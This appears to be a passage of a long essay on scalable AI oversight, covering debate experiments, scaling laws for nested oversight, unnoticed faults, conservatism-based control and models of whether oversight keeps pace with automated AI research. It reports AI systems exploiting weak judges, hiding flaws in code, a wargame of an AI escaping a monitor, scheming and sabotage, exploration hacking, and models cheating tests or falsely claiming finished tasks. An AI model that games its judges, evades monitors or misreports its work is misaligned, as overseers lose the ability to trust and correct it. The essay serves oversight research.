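Some of the work needed to keep supervision reliable as systems improve cannot start until near-human systems exist. Judges have to practise on the kind of arguments these systems make, using questions whose answers eventually become known. Carro and colleagues found that judges who were very confident after a debate were more often right. A developer could therefore give confident verdicts more weight, but would have to check that confidence still predicted accuracy with stronger debaters and other kinds of task.

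Other failures appear only during training. Carro and colleagues cite a study by Wells and others in which training debaters against a weaker model judge raised accuracy on mathematics problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. Because nobody can list such exploits in advance, developers have to train long enough for them to appear and then distinguish them from real improvement, preferably on tasks people care about.

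Developers then have to repair the method and try again on the next generation. Suppose that studying one system's failures takes three months and training its successor takes another three. A 56-month window allows nine of these rounds, and a 32-month window allows five. A three-month window allows none, so developers would have to go through it with whatever method they had when it opened. This is a reason not to dismiss oversight research if the transition is fast, since only work finished beforehand could help.

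### Problems that nobody notices

All of this repair depends on someone noticing a problem. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the case for a slow transition fails at this step. His example is a popular portable air conditioner with one hose. It blows waste heat out of the window along with some of the room's air, and hot outdoor air leaks into the home to replace it. A second hose would prevent this by bringing in outdoor air to carry the heat away. Buyers still gave the machine 4.7 stars out of 5, and Wentworth found no review that mentioned the leak. If customers don't notice a fault, the manufacturer has little reason to fix it, even after another five years on the market.

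Wentworth expects AI developers to fix the faults they can see, whether the transition is fast or slow. In *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, he writes that he expects catastrophe to come mainly from major problems that nobody can recognise, because nobody yet understands the right technical topics well enough. Further trial and error would mostly fail to fix those problems.

He has illustrated the point with a toy model. A group of researchers can find 80 per cent of a system's problems but will never find the other 20 per cent, because it doesn't occur to them to ask the right questions. They find half of the findable problems in the first week, another quarter in the next two weeks, another eighth in the four weeks after that, and so on. After 15 weeks, roughly the length of the three-month window, they have found 75 per cent of all the problems. Extending the window to 127 weeks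 (nearly two and a half years), more than eight times as long, raises the total to just over 79 per cent.

The usual reply is that a fault that escapes weeks of testing may still show up after months or years, and that raising the chance of finding each problem by a few percentage points can be decisive if a single missed problem is enough for disaster. If there are ten fatal problems, each found independently at the rates in Wentworth's model, the chance of finding all ten is about 52 per cent after 15 weeks and about 92 per cent after 127. The extra time is very valuable in that case. But if even one of the ten cannot be found, the chance of finding them all is zero at both dates.

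The disagreement is therefore about how likely it is that every fatal problem can be found. Wentworth thinks this is extremely unlikely. A moderate probability is enough for his critics' argument, because extra time would then raise the chance of success by a useful amount. Little evidence exists to settle the question, and the toy model provides none because it assumes the unfindable fifth from the start.

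Wentworth tested the air conditioner by building a second hose out of cardboard. He predicted that it would increase the difference between outdoor and indoor temperature by at least 50 per cent, but the increase was 10 per cent with the fan on low and 19 per cent with the fan on high. He then noticed that the room stayed well below the outdoor temperature even with the machine off. Relative to that baseline, the machine cooled the room by 1.4°C with one hose and 2.8°C with two, in line with his original guess of a factor of two. He had not planned this analysis and warns readers to be suspicious of it. He kept his general view, but admitted to "a slight concern" that he was avoiding evidence against it.

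One household appliance is weak evidence about AI either way, but the episode shows fairly well how people find hidden faults. The first measurement missed most of what it was meant to capture, and getting a better one required a control run and an argument with critics, both of which take time. A commenter also pointed out that the one-hose air conditioner had cooled the room to a comfortable temperature, so buyers may have got what they wanted at a lower price. People know about and tolerate some of the faults that markets leave unfixed.

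AI researchers can study unnoticed failures by creating some on purpose. *AgentHorizon* (2026) pairs recordings of people doing long computer tasks with slightly different instructions, so that a run looks complete but misses a requirement. Eleven AI judges struggled to spot the failures, and giving them tools did not consistently help. Without such a test, a developer could easily assume these judges were reliable. The test measures their weakness, which lets developers check whether the next version improves. However, it covers only the kinds of failure that someone has thought to plant, so it does not address Wentworth's worry about the rest.

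With debate, the judge no longer has to think of the right question if the opponent can. Wentworth counts a fifth of problems as unfindable. Progress on debate could make some of these findable, and more time would then help people find them. Obfuscated arguments and exploration hacking could still keep others hidden.

An AI system in training is also harder to evaluate than the air conditioner, which stays the same while people examine it. Training keeps changing the system to suit its judge, so a developer who fixes only the visible faults may end up with a system whose remaining faults are all hidden. Wentworth allows that time helps people build mathematical tools for understanding what goes on inside a system, but he doubts the value of extra months spent experimenting on weak systems. A long window is therefore most useful for oversight research if people use it to search for failures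 they have not yet seen, and much less useful if they only patch the ones they have.

### The case for a slow, continuous takeoff

According to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, many people at the company have held that the safest path is short timelines with a slow takeoff, meaning that general AI arrives soon and then improves slowly. The argument works best if the takeoff is also continuous, because each generation is then only slightly stronger than the last and older systems can help align newer ones.

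Some argue that developing powerful AI sooner would allow more time to supervise near-human systems, because an early start makes a slow takeoff more likely. Only a few companies are at the frontier now, and they may find it easier to coordinate than the larger number that could follow. Developing AI early also leaves less time for unused computing power to build up that a later breakthrough could exploit all at once. Supporters add that researchers learn more in a month of working with powerful systems than in a month of preparing for them.

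Whether hurrying AI development helps oversight research depends on how much more useful a month of research is once near-human systems are available. Suppose hurrying starts the window for supervising these systems 12 months earlier and makes it 4 months longer. Researchers would lose 12 months of preparation and gain 4 months of access, which is worthwhile only if a month inside the window is more than three times as useful as a month before it. That may be true for training judges and finding exploits, but it is less plausible for the theory of debate, which has advanced for years without near-human systems.

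A company can also start early on its own, but the slow takeoff that is supposed to follow depends on the technology and on what rivals do. The early start has largely happened. The evidence for a slow takeoff is less encouraging, since METR estimates that the pace of improvement at Anthropic has roughly doubled. Companies can use the chips they buy early to run AI systems that do research, as well as for larger training runs, so using up spare computing power in advance does not guarantee slower progress later.

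*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) argues that if people hand alignment research over to AI entirely, building that AI is the last alignment work they do. That AI is either aligned or not, and later generations inherit the result. The paper allows a possible exception if the AI could faithfully simulate people and so keep getting something like their input. This objection to having each generation help align the next is much weaker while people still check the work and can reject it, which they can do competently only while the oversight window is open.

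Joe Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety* describes a related "sweet spot" in which AI systems are strong enough to contribute a great deal to safety work but not yet strong enough to overpower the people using them. He thinks disaster is likely if AI labour greatly speeds up AI development without helping safety work to a comparable degree, at least where the safety problems are fairly hard and nobody restrains development. The sweet spot need not coincide with the oversight window, which closes when people can no longer judge the systems' work. That could happen while the systems are still too weak to take over. Companies would then have AI that could improve safety research but no dependable way to tell which of its proposals to accept.

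## How the size of each capability jump affects oversight

When a company has trained a new system, the best available judge is usually a person helped by the previous system, so the capability gap between the judge and the new system is about as large as the jump between the two systems. Smaller jumps narrow this gap, but developers then have to oversee more systems to reach a given level of ability, and oversight could fail on each one.

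### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on this trade-off. American regulators want the chance that a nuclear reactor damages its core to stay below 1 in 10,000 per year, whereas claims about chains of AI overseers had mostly been qualitative. Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to get past it. Both players have Elo ratings, as chess players do, and the overseer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between them:

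P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((overseen rating − overseer rating) / 400))

An overseer with the same rating as the system wins half its games. An overseer rated 200 points higher than the system wins 76 per cent, one rated 400 points higher wins 91 per cent, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9 per cent.

Every model gets two ratings in each game, one for overseeing and one for evading oversight, which Engels and colleagues calculate from matches between all pairs of models. They compare these with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The Arena rating, g, is their rough measure of general ability. They propose that a model's rating in any one game depends on g in three phases:

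- E₁ when g is at or below a threshold g₁
- E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and a second threshold g₂
- E₂ when g is at or above g₂

Below g₁, extra general ability doesn't improve a player's results, as with toddlers, who lose every game of chess. Between g₁ and g₂, each additional point of general ability adds α points to the player's rating in the game. Above g₂, extra ability no longer helps, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. Engels and colleagues tested this on a counting game with a known winning strategy, by having models write programs that played one another. The ratings broadly followed the three phases, with some deviations among the weaker models.

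They then ran four games meant to resemble oversight. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them. In debate, the judge is the overseer. In a code-review game, one model hides a flaw in a program and another looks for it. In a wargame, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates the events and decides who won.

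Greater general ability helped overseers and the systems they oversaw by different amounts. In Mafia both sides improved, but the villagers, who act as the overseers, improved faster. In debate and the wargame, overseers improved while the overseen systems hardly did. The code-review game was the only one in which ability helped the overseen systems more. Stronger models did better there because more of their attempts produced a working program, not because their flaws were harder to spot.

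### Dividing a large jump into steps

In nested oversight, each trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Engels and colleagues count the chain as successful only if every overseer wins, so they multiply the overseers' chances of winning at each step to get the chain's chance of success.

Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point to both ratings, and that an overseer is 600 points ahead of an overseen system with the same general ability. Developers want to supervise a system 2,000 points more able than their first overseer. If they do it in n equal steps, each overseer faces a system 2,000/n points more able than itself, less its lead of 600, and the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

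P(success) = [1 + 10^((2000/n − 600) / 400)]^(−n)

| Steps | Points per step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 9% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 500 | 64% | 17% |
| 10 | 200 | 91% | 39% |
| 20 | 100 | 95% | 33% |
| 40 | 50 | 96% | 19% |

In a single jump, the overseer is 1,400 points behind and has almost no chance of succeeding. Dividing the jump into smaller steps helps because each new overseer has the 600-point lead again. Each overseer is 400 points behind with two steps and 100 points ahead with four.

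Making the steps smaller eventually stops helping, because an overseer with a 600-point lead still loses about 3 per cent of its games against a system of exactly equal general ability. Even the smallest step carries at least that risk. Going from ten steps to twenty cuts the chance of failure at each step from 9 per cent to 5 per cent but doubles the number of steps. The best number here is 11, which gives a 38.7 per cent chance that oversight succeeds at every step. Engels and colleagues show that when a game strongly favours the overseer, the best step size approaches about 174 points (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10), whatever the total distance.

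Smaller steps don't help if the overseen side has the lead at equal general ability. Suppose the overseer is 200 points behind at equal general ability and has to supervise a system 400 points more able. In one jump, it is 600 points behind and succeeds 3 per cent of the time. In two steps, it is 400 points behind each time and succeeds 9 per cent of the time per step, but only 0.8 per cent overall. In four steps, its overall success rate is about 0.05 per cent. Each small step is easier than the large one, but the overseer starts each step 200 points behind. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best when the game is even or very heavily favours the overseen side, and their numerical results suggest the same for the cases in between.

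Oversight research helps far more in a continuous takeoff, where capability rises in small steps, than in a single jump, provided that the overseer starts with a lead. Suppose that a better method raises this lead from 600 to 800 points. The chance of success then rises from 39 to 73 per cent if capability increases in ten steps, but only from 0.03 to 0.1 per cent if it increases in a single jump.

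Jumps of a constant size also become harder to oversee if general ability helps the overseen side more than the overseer. Suppose that each point of general ability still adds one point to the overseer's rating but adds 1.5 to the overseen side's. With 200-point steps, the overseer's lead shrinks by 100 points each game, from 300 in the first to zero in the fourth. Developers would therefore need to know how both ratings change as models improve, as well as how much stronger the next model is.

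The formula does not include calendar time, but time matters when developers have to repeat the oversight process. If each round of oversight has a 5 per cent chance of a failure that permanently ends human control, the chance of still having control falls to half after about 13.5 rounds. That takes 54 months with a round every four months, but only 27 weeks in a fast takeoff with small steps and a round every two weeks.

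### Success rates in the four games

Engels and colleagues also estimated how often nested oversight would succeed in their own games, using the best number of steps in each case. When the final system was 400 points more able than the first overseer, the estimated success rate was 51.7 per cent in debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in the code-review game and 9.4 per cent in the wargame. The debate figure is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while a player acting at random in the other games almost never wins.

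These estimates assume that the straight lines Engels and colleagues fitted continue beyond the data. The models in the study had Arena ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, so none of the experiments included a 400-point gap. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and an Arena rating partly measures whether people like a model's answers.

Engels and colleagues instructed the models in these games to deceive the overseer, because they could not retrain the many proprietary models they used. A model that learned to deceive over a long period of training might be much better at it. The games were also simple. Many of the hidden flaws in the code would have been obvious to a person, and describing an escape to a narrator is very different from carrying one out. In the debate game, the debaters argued against each other in earnest, but advanced systems might cooperate to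 mislead the judge.

The biggest simplification is probably the assumption that the steps are independent. If the same few weaknesses decide every game, an overseer that wins the first will probably win the rest, and the chain will succeed more often than the product of the individual win probabilities. But a subtle fault could pass from one overseer to its successor and make later failures more likely. Winning a game also doesn't guarantee a trustworthy successor, because a developer who catches a model misbehaving still has to fix it, though they may get several attempts.

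For these reasons, the percentages are poor estimates of how well real oversight would work. The point about small steps is more reliable, because it requires only that the chance of failure at each step never falls to zero.

### What a weak judge needs from a debate

Elo ratings summarise who wins, but they don't show how a weaker judge could catch a stronger system's false claims. Other experiments test this directly. In one common design, the judge answers questions about a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that only the debaters have read. The debaters can show the judge verified quotations. A judge who guessed would be right 50 per cent of the time.

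As Julian Michael recounts in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Khan and others found in 2024 that judges became more accurate as debaters became better at winning. In consultancy, where one model argues for an answer with no opponent, judges became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive. That comparison was flawed because the AI judge agreed with the consultant about 90 per cent of the time. Arnesen and others later trained a better-calibrated judge and a model that practised debating against itself, and judges were again more accurate with stronger debaters.

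Kenton and others at Google DeepMind extended the tests in 2024 to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Their debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges included much weaker models such as Gemma 7B. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. This suggests some of the earlier gains came from debaters passing on text the judge lacked. The main advantage of a new, more capable model over its judge is better reasoning, so the tests without hidden text are closer to the problem a capability jump creates.

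*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tries to explain when debate works in such tests. In its experiments, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic (the same model in another role) agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline is consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its own solution. The gain over this baseline is in points on a 100-point score that gives equal weight to spotting correct and incorrect solutions. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts after a debate in which the judge had checked the solution for itself.

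| Task | Stronger model / judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | 100% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | 91% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | +14.0 | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | +1.4 | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | 53% |

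The last two gains are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge got a simpler prompt, mostly because consultancy did better.

Debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain the results, because two of the coding pairs have nearly the same gap and debate helped only one of them. In the pairs that gained nothing, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without testing it. Judges in the successful pairs ended up within 3 points of the critic's score, so debate raised them to about the critic's level but not beyond it.

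A large gap can be an advantage. Debate helped both logic pairs, which had the widest gaps in problem-solving ability, because the critic could point to a specific inconsistency that the judge could confirm. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions, which matters a good deal in training. However, five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and both kinds of problem have answers that are easy to confirm once someone has found the error. A stronger critic helps less if its criticism is as hard to check as the original answer.

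The experiments by Carro and colleagues, described earlier for people and two AI judges, also included three small open models as judges. All three became less accurate after reading the debates. Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, worse than guessing, while the falls in the other two were not statistically significant. Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger judge, rose from 92.9 to 96.0 per cent, which was also not significant. So the AI judges furthest below the debaters did worst, although people improved despite also being far below the debaters.

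Adding more weak judges did little to make up for the gap. Panels of seven AI judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of one model discuss a debate, a judge who alone held the correct answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong answer corrected it 17.7 per cent of the time. Panels of different models showed the reverse pattern. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, a small improvement given that these panels need seven times as much judging as a single judge.

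### When training widens the gap

The debaters stay the same in all of these tests, but in real training the model keeps improving, so the gap can grow within a single generation. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this case.

Researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The setup imitates a company that uses its previous model to train its next one. The judge could solve about 67 per cent of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge. In the baseline, the judge alone decided whether each solution was correct. In the debate version, the model also played a critic that argued against the solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

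Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less related to the truth. Adding a critic kept the verdicts reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic, 72.6 per cent without it, and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training on an unaided judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers.

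The difference in peak accuracy is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider it less important than accuracy staying near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they can't stop training at the right moment. When the judge was even weaker, the baseline model learned to fool it sooner, but adding a round in which the solver replied to the critic compensated for the weaker judge. This is fairly direct evidence that a better protocol can make up for a somewhat larger capability gap between model and judge.

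To get this result, Kenton and colleagues had to limit critics to 150 words. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers think training with debate will probably teach critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in a similar way. The limit also prevents a critic from explaining a complicated error, which will matter more as the work becomes harder.

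Wells and others, whose debaters learned to exploit their judge, used a similar design but found that the problem became worse with training. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the starting point. The model in the other study could already solve most of the math problems, so its trainers limited how much it could reason to leave room for improvement. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing only the difficulty of the problems. Both studies also used mathematics, where one error can invalidate a solution, and in neither was the model far more capable than the judge.

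### Limiting violations by a stronger system

Debate is meant to produce correct verdicts. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) instead proposes calibrated collective oversight, a method meant to limit how often a stronger system does something undesirable while it works. The method uses several weaker overseers that don't have to understand the system's plans or agree about what it should do.

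Before each action, the system rates its options according to its own preferences. Each overseer also scores every option, including a cautious fallback such as doing nothing. An option's penalty is the total amount by which the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the fallback. The system must then choose the option with the highest value of

own rating − λ × penalty

where λ sets how cautious it has to be. Suppose that a coding agent rates a sweeping change at 10, a small change at 8 and doing nothing at 0, and that the penalties are 4, 1 and 0. If λ is 0, the agent makes the sweeping change. If λ is 1, the scores become 6, 7 and 0, and it makes the small one. Once λ reaches 8, it does nothing.

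The method adjusts λ after every action. If the operator will accept violations in 5 per cent of actions, λ rises by 0.95 of a fixed amount after a violation and falls by 0.05 of that amount after an acceptable action. Nineteen acceptable actions cancel one violation, so λ rises overall if more than 5 per cent of actions are violations. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate will not exceed the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided that a high enough λ eventually eliminates the harm. That condition requires a safe fallback.

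In reported experiments on a modified set of software-repair tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent. In a set of text-based games that record unethical acts, the method substantially reduced violations while preserving the agent's reward. The observed rates were close to the targets in both settings.

The guarantee does not depend on the size of the capability gap. If a much stronger model replaces the old one and causes more violations, λ rises until the violation rate returns to its target, and at worst the model does nothing useful. However, λ rises only after a violation has happened and someone has recognised it. Both limits matter more after a large jump, because the new model may cause harm that nobody recognises, or do serious damage before λ rises. The method is therefore better suited to frequent, visible mistakes than to new kinds of failure.

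### Abilities that appear suddenly

Planning a chain of small steps requires some idea of how large the next one will be. One objection to relying on debate is that nobody has made a principled case that a model could not suddenly acquire a particular dangerous ability. Such jumps may be uncommon, and people often take reassurance from the fairly smooth rise in general capability so far, but a single jump could be enough for oversight to fail.

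The objection also holds that systems too weak to cause a catastrophe will probably not speed up the most important alignment research very much, so developers will keep wanting stronger ones. Developers will then need to know in advance when their oversight method will fail catastrophically. They seem unlikely to learn this from tests on existing models, because a new generation can often solve kinds of problems the previous one could not.

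The model used by Engels and colleagues contains such a threshold. If a skill begins to improve only when general ability reaches g₁, tests on weaker models will show a flat line. Developers could easily mistake this for evidence that the skill doesn't grow with general ability, when in fact no model has yet reached the threshold.

One unexpected jump can greatly reduce a chain's chance of success. In the ten-step example, suppose the new system at the sixth step gains an ability that adds 800 points to its skill at evading oversight. The overseer goes from 400 points ahead to 400 behind, and its chance of success at that step falls from 91 to 9 per cent. Even if the other nine steps keep their original odds, the chance that the whole chain succeeds drops from 39 to about 4 per cent. General ability still rose by only 200 points at that step, so approximate continuity in general capability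 would not have ruled this out.

Defenders of debate partly answer this concern by pointing out that when two debaters are copies of the same model, both gain any new ability at once, so the critic can use it to expose what the other debater is doing. A scheming model would still have to argue as convincingly as it could on most questions, because training would otherwise remove its scheming. A trained judge listening to two much more capable experts would then probably reach a better conclusion than by thinking about the problem alone. Researchers can also test whether the oversight fails by training models to sabotage research in fields that resemble alignment and checking whether it catches them.

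This answer fails if the new ability also makes exploration hacking possible, since both debaters could then withhold the arguments that would reveal a deception. Sabotage tests can find such failures in models researchers already have, but they cannot show how far the next model is from a threshold that no model has crossed. Their ability to find existing failures is still a good reason to run them on every new model before giving it any role in overseeing the next.

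## Whether oversight research can keep pace when AI does the research

In a three-month oversight window, human researchers would barely finish studying one system before developers replaced it. The main hope for so short a window is automated alignment research, in which near-human systems, supervised by people, do the alignment research that their successors need. If it works, the AI labour that shortens the window also speeds up the research that has to fit into it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models that already help to build their successors can help as much with aligning them.

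In an essay, Carlsmith argues that people should first aim for AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that building such a system is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the AI researcher first and have its help with the rest. People may also be able to build the AI researcher unaided but not the superintelligence.

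The plan can fail in several ways even if the systems are capable enough. Scheming systems might sabotage the research or hold back their best ideas. Alignment is a young field, so there may be too few examples of good work to train on. Developers might also give the project too little computing power or staff, or run out of time. But Carlsmith gives most of his attention to the problem that people may be unable to tell whether the research is any good, which can arise even with systems that aren't scheming.

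### Judging the research

An AI trained to do alignment research learns from the scores its work receives, so a scorer who can't tell a sound paper from a plausible but flawed one will reward both. Using AI to do alignment research therefore requires the kind of oversight that the research is supposed to provide.

How serious this is depends on the kind of research, and Carlsmith distinguishes three. Some work has a clear metric. For example, a researcher who wants a model to flatter users less can measure how often it flatters them before and after a change in training. Other work is empirical in the way biology is. Researchers have to judge whether an experiment was worth running and what its results mean, which they can't do with a single metric, but later experiments can usually refute the predictions of a wrong interpretation. Conceptual work has neither a metric nor a decisive experiment,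 so people can only think about it and argue. In alignment, it includes working out the ways AI might cause a catastrophe and judging whether a safety plan covers them all. Carlsmith counts the original 2018 debate proposal as conceptual, since nobody could test it properly at the time.

People have a good record of judging empirical science and a poor one in fields such as philosophy and futurism, where experts disagree for generations. Carlsmith therefore suggests automating the empirical work first. Large numbers of AI researchers could run experiments on debate and other oversight methods, including some that no person has thought of, and people could then use the best ones to judge conceptual work. People would only need these methods to judge research at the level of top human experts, which is much easier than judging a superintelligence.

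He is cautiously optimistic that people can reach this first stage without major conceptual advances that they would need AI to make. If they can't, the plan is circular, because they would be relying on AI for the research they cannot yet check. The meaning of "top human expert" is also unclear in a field whose experts disagree about which existing work is valuable.

Commercial pressure should help oversight research, since companies that want AI to do biology or design products also have to judge work without a clear metric. But Carlsmith warns that solutions from other sciences might arrive too late in an intelligence explosion. In a slow takeoff, alignment researchers could borrow methods that drug companies had spent years testing. A fast takeoff could begin with AI research, where feedback is quick, and be nearly over before anyone had automated biology.

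Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are more worried. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they assume for the sake of argument that the AIs doing the research are not scheming. The research still has to end in a judgement of how likely the next system is to be safe to deploy. No one can measure this directly, because that would mean putting the system in a position to do serious harm and watching what it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and then decide how much they can infer from the results about behaviour in more dangerous circumstances.

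An overall safety assessment also has to combine many results that may share the same flaw. Suppose that each of ten studies has an even chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model. If the studies are independent, all ten will clear it about once in 1,000 cases. Now suppose that all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, which has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and that every study will clear the model if it is. All ten will then clear the model at least one time in ten. An assessment that treated the studies as independent would be far too confident, even if every study were correct given its stated assumptions.

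Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse when AI does the research. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. AI can also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the model is being tested for scheming. Current models already give some cause for concern. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29 per cent of samples.

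In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes, but in alignment the evidence of a mistake may be a misaligned system that developers have already deployed. Debate could help by directing a judge to the weakest step in an argument, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing protocols are enough. Experts will still disagree about steps that depend on judgement, and no protocol handles correlated evidence satisfactorily. Prover-estimator debate has a related limit, because the proof that stable arguments exist relies on independent evidence. A better protocol for correlated evidence is therefore one of the more useful things oversight researchers could produce before AI takes over their work.

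### A race between capability and oversight

Even if people could judge all the research, oversight might improve more slowly than the systems it is meant for. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, model this as a race. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who designed the debate protocol described earlier.) They start from Chan and colleagues' growth model, in which AI software of quality A supplies the labour that improves it, and transfer a fixed share θ of that labour to oversight:

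dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × ((1−θ)kA)^λ

dS/dt = c_S × S^(1−β_S) × (θkA)^(λ_S)

S stands for oversight capability, which includes alignment, control and monitoring. As before, λ measures how much extra labour speeds up capability research, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. λ_S and β_S measure the same things for oversight research. The constants c, c_S and k set the scale.

The growth exponent of capability is λ − β, which is 1.40 − 1.01 = 0.39 on Chan and colleagues' central estimates. Because this is positive, A becomes infinite at a finite date in the equations. Nobody takes this blow-up as a prediction, but it provides a limit at which to compare S and A. Li and colleagues prove that as the blow-up approaches, S/A falls towards zero if oversight's growth exponent, λ_S − β_S, is below 0.39, rises without limit if it is above 0.39, and settles at a constant if it equals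 0.39.

In the following invented cases, β_S is 1.01, the same as for capability, and only the benefit of extra labour differs. The last column applies once the starting values of S and A no longer matter. It follows from S/A then changing in proportion to A^((oversight's exponent − 0.39) / β_S).

| Benefit of extra labour (λ_S) | Oversight's growth exponent | S/A after capability grows 1,000-fold |
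|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −0.01 | falls to about 6% of its earlier value |
| 1.40 | 0.39 | stays the same |
| 1.80 | 0.79 | rises to about 15 times its earlier value |

In the first case, oversight still improves, getting about 65 times better while capability gets 1,000 times better. If λ_S is below 0.39, oversight approaches a ceiling while capability grows without limit. That could happen if most oversight studies had to wait for human judges, so that doubling the number of AI researchers hardly sped up the studies.

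Raising the share θ multiplies the speeds of oversight and capability research by different constants but leaves the exponents unchanged. If the exponents differ, no change in the share can permanently offset the difference in growth. If they are equal, the powers cancel and the share determines where the ratio settles. In the middle case, with equal constants c and c_S, the ratio settles at about 0.05 if oversight gets 10 per cent of the labour and about 0.15 if it gets 20 per cent.

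Oversight's share also matters in the other cases. In the first case, raising it from 20 to 40 per cent makes S about three times as high at any given level of capability. The ratio still falls, but when it reaches any particular low value, capability is about 15 times higher than it would have been with the smaller share. That might be enough for developers who need oversight to last only until they have one trustworthy AI researcher.

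Li and colleagues similarly say that a policy can greatly change how much time people have to intervene even if it doesn't change the eventual regime, and that nothing in the model shows fixed spending on safety to be useless. They also say they are assuming that S/A measures whether oversight is adequate. That assumption is doubtful for debate, where a judge can be less capable than the debaters overall as long as it can check the points they dispute, so the ratio might fall for a long time without doing harm. The second equation also counts all AI labour as progress, whereas Bowkis and colleagues fear that some of it will produce convincing mistakes. Research that leads developers to trust a faulty method would lower S.

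The outcome depends on two numbers, λ_S and β_S, that nobody has estimated. Li and colleagues suggest measuring both, along with how much companies spend on oversight.

### Diverting labour and delaying deployment

Moving labour to oversight also directly slows capability growth. If a constant 20 per cent of AI labour moves from capability research to oversight, growth at every level of capability falls to 0.8^1.40, or about 73 per cent, of its original rate. Everything then takes about 37 per cent longer, so on Chan and colleagues' figures the blow-up would come about 26 months after full automation instead of about 19. The accelerating oversight window in the earlier example would grow from about 15 months to a little over 20, which is long enough for one more round of studying a system and training its successor. If λ were 1 rather than 1.40, the delay would be 25 per cent.

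Diverting a constant share of the research workforce does not prevent the blow-up if that share is below 100 per cent, but diverting a rising share can. Li and colleagues calculate that capability would grow at a steady exponential rate if the diverted share reached 47 per cent when AI was ten times as capable as today and 85 per cent when it was a thousand times as capable. A company would have to give up more and more of its research workforce when that workforce was most valuable to it.

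Oversight can fall behind even when the blow-up is prevented, as an example from Li and colleagues shows. They set λ to 2 and β to 1, divert just enough labour to oversight to keep capability growing exponentially, and assume that oversight ideas quickly become harder to find (λ_S is 1 and β_S is 2). If oversight (S) and capability (A) both start at 1, S is only about 140 when A reaches 10,000, even though oversight is by then receiving 99 per cent of the labour.

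If every software improvement takes a fixed time D to join the workforce, capability cannot become infinite in finite time, whatever the values of λ and β. The same is true with Ord's minimum generation time. During any period of length D, the workforce consists of software that existed when the period began, so it can make only finite progress.

Growth can still be extremely fast. With a three-month delay and the same central estimates, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software 100 times as good as at the start would be 10,000 times as good 6.4 months later, and 100 million times as good after another 6.4 months. But each new system exists for three months before it helps to build anything, which gives overseers time to examine it. A company could create such a delay by requiring tests before any model does research. The result holds only if every improvement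 has to wait, and a model that rewrites its own software tools during the tests would get around the delay.

Li and colleagues model the race, the diversion of labour and the delay separately, and they do not work out how oversight fares under a delay. They leave out limits on computing power and data, use Chan and colleagues' estimates only as illustrations, and say that none of the dates are forecasts.

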